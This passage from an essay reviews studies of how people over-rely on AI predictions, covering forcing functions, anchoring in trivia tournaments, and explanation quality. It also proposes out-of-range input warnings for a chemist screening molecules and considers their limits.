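The evidence is mixed, however. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, every participant decided alone before seeing the model's prediction, yet those who used the language-model chat still accepted 93% of the wrong ones. Just asking people to reflect on their trust also does little. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), over-reliance was 34.8%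 among people who had to report their trust and 37.2% among those who did not.

Experts may behave differently. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players competed in small teams. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. They gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in only 1.7% of cases.

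But answering first can also anchor people to a wrong answer. When a team started with a wrong answer and one of the AI systems repeated it, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% of opportunities overall. A chemist who expects her molecule to be insoluble could similarly give too much weight to any sentence in a narrative that agrees with her. Everyone in the tournaments answered before seeing the suggestions, so the study can't show whether answering first caused either the low over-reliance or the anchoring.

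The players also gave up wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. They sometimes judged explanations poorly, favouring those with quotations and wording close to the question, although signs of real understanding better predicted a right answer.

Writing down an estimate takes a minute, compared with two weeks for synthesis. If the chemist is screening thousands of molecules, she can write estimates only for the few she intends to make. She also may not have an opinion worth recording about an unfamiliar class of compounds.

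### A separate warning before the narrative

When researchers corrupted the inputs to the electricity forecasts, simulated readers caught half as many of the bad forecasts with narratives as without. Lukassen and colleagues therefore propose checking for unusual inputs separately and showing the result before the narrative, where fluent text can't smooth it over. They suggest comparing each input with the range of values in the training data. An ordinary program can do this without a language model:

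1. For each feature, find the values that cut off the lowest and highest 1% of the training data.
2. Compare the new case with those limits.
3. If any feature falls outside them, show a warning, such as "Molecular weight is 31. Almost no molecule in the training data is this light."

This would have worked well in their experiment, because every corrupted forecast included a value outside the range of the data. Lukassen and colleagues did not test the warning, and they say its effect on simulated or human readers is an open question.

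Such a check would miss other errors, such as a weekly figure that is absurd for January but would be normal for July. It might also miss the impossible molecule with three aromatic rings and a weight of 80, since each number could be within its range. Long lists of features would cause false alarms. With three independent features, about 6% of ordinary molecules would fall outside at least one range. With 100, about 87% would, and the chemist would soon learn to ignore the warning.

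A better check measures how unusual the whole case is. The reliability score in the skin-lesion study did roughly this. It tested whether the model's internal representation of a photograph stayed consistent with those of similar training images from layer to layer. A low score meant the prediction deserved caution even if the melanoma score looked decisive. Every participant saw the reliability score, so the study can't show whether it helped.

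People sometimes notice unfamiliar cases without help. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), participants agreed with an AI less often on out-of-distribution inputs in two tasks about predicting reoffending. This did not happen in a task based on short texts, perhaps because the texts gave participants too little information to form their own view. A chemist might recognise an odd structure but can't see which molecules are missing from the training data.

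A separate uncertainty display can also reassure people. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI system's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans, with and without a display of its uncertainty. With the display, they trusted the outlines more (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5) and took 39 seconds per review instead of 45. They may have saved time by usefully focusing on areas where the system was unsure, but they may also have looked less carefully at everything else, and average trust scores don't show which happened.

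The same could happen with a warning about unusual inputs. Once the chemist is used to seeing these warnings, she may take the absence of one to mean that the prediction is safe. But it only means that the training data included similar molecules, and the model may have been wrong about those too. Showing the model's errors on the nearest measured compounds with every prediction would be safer.
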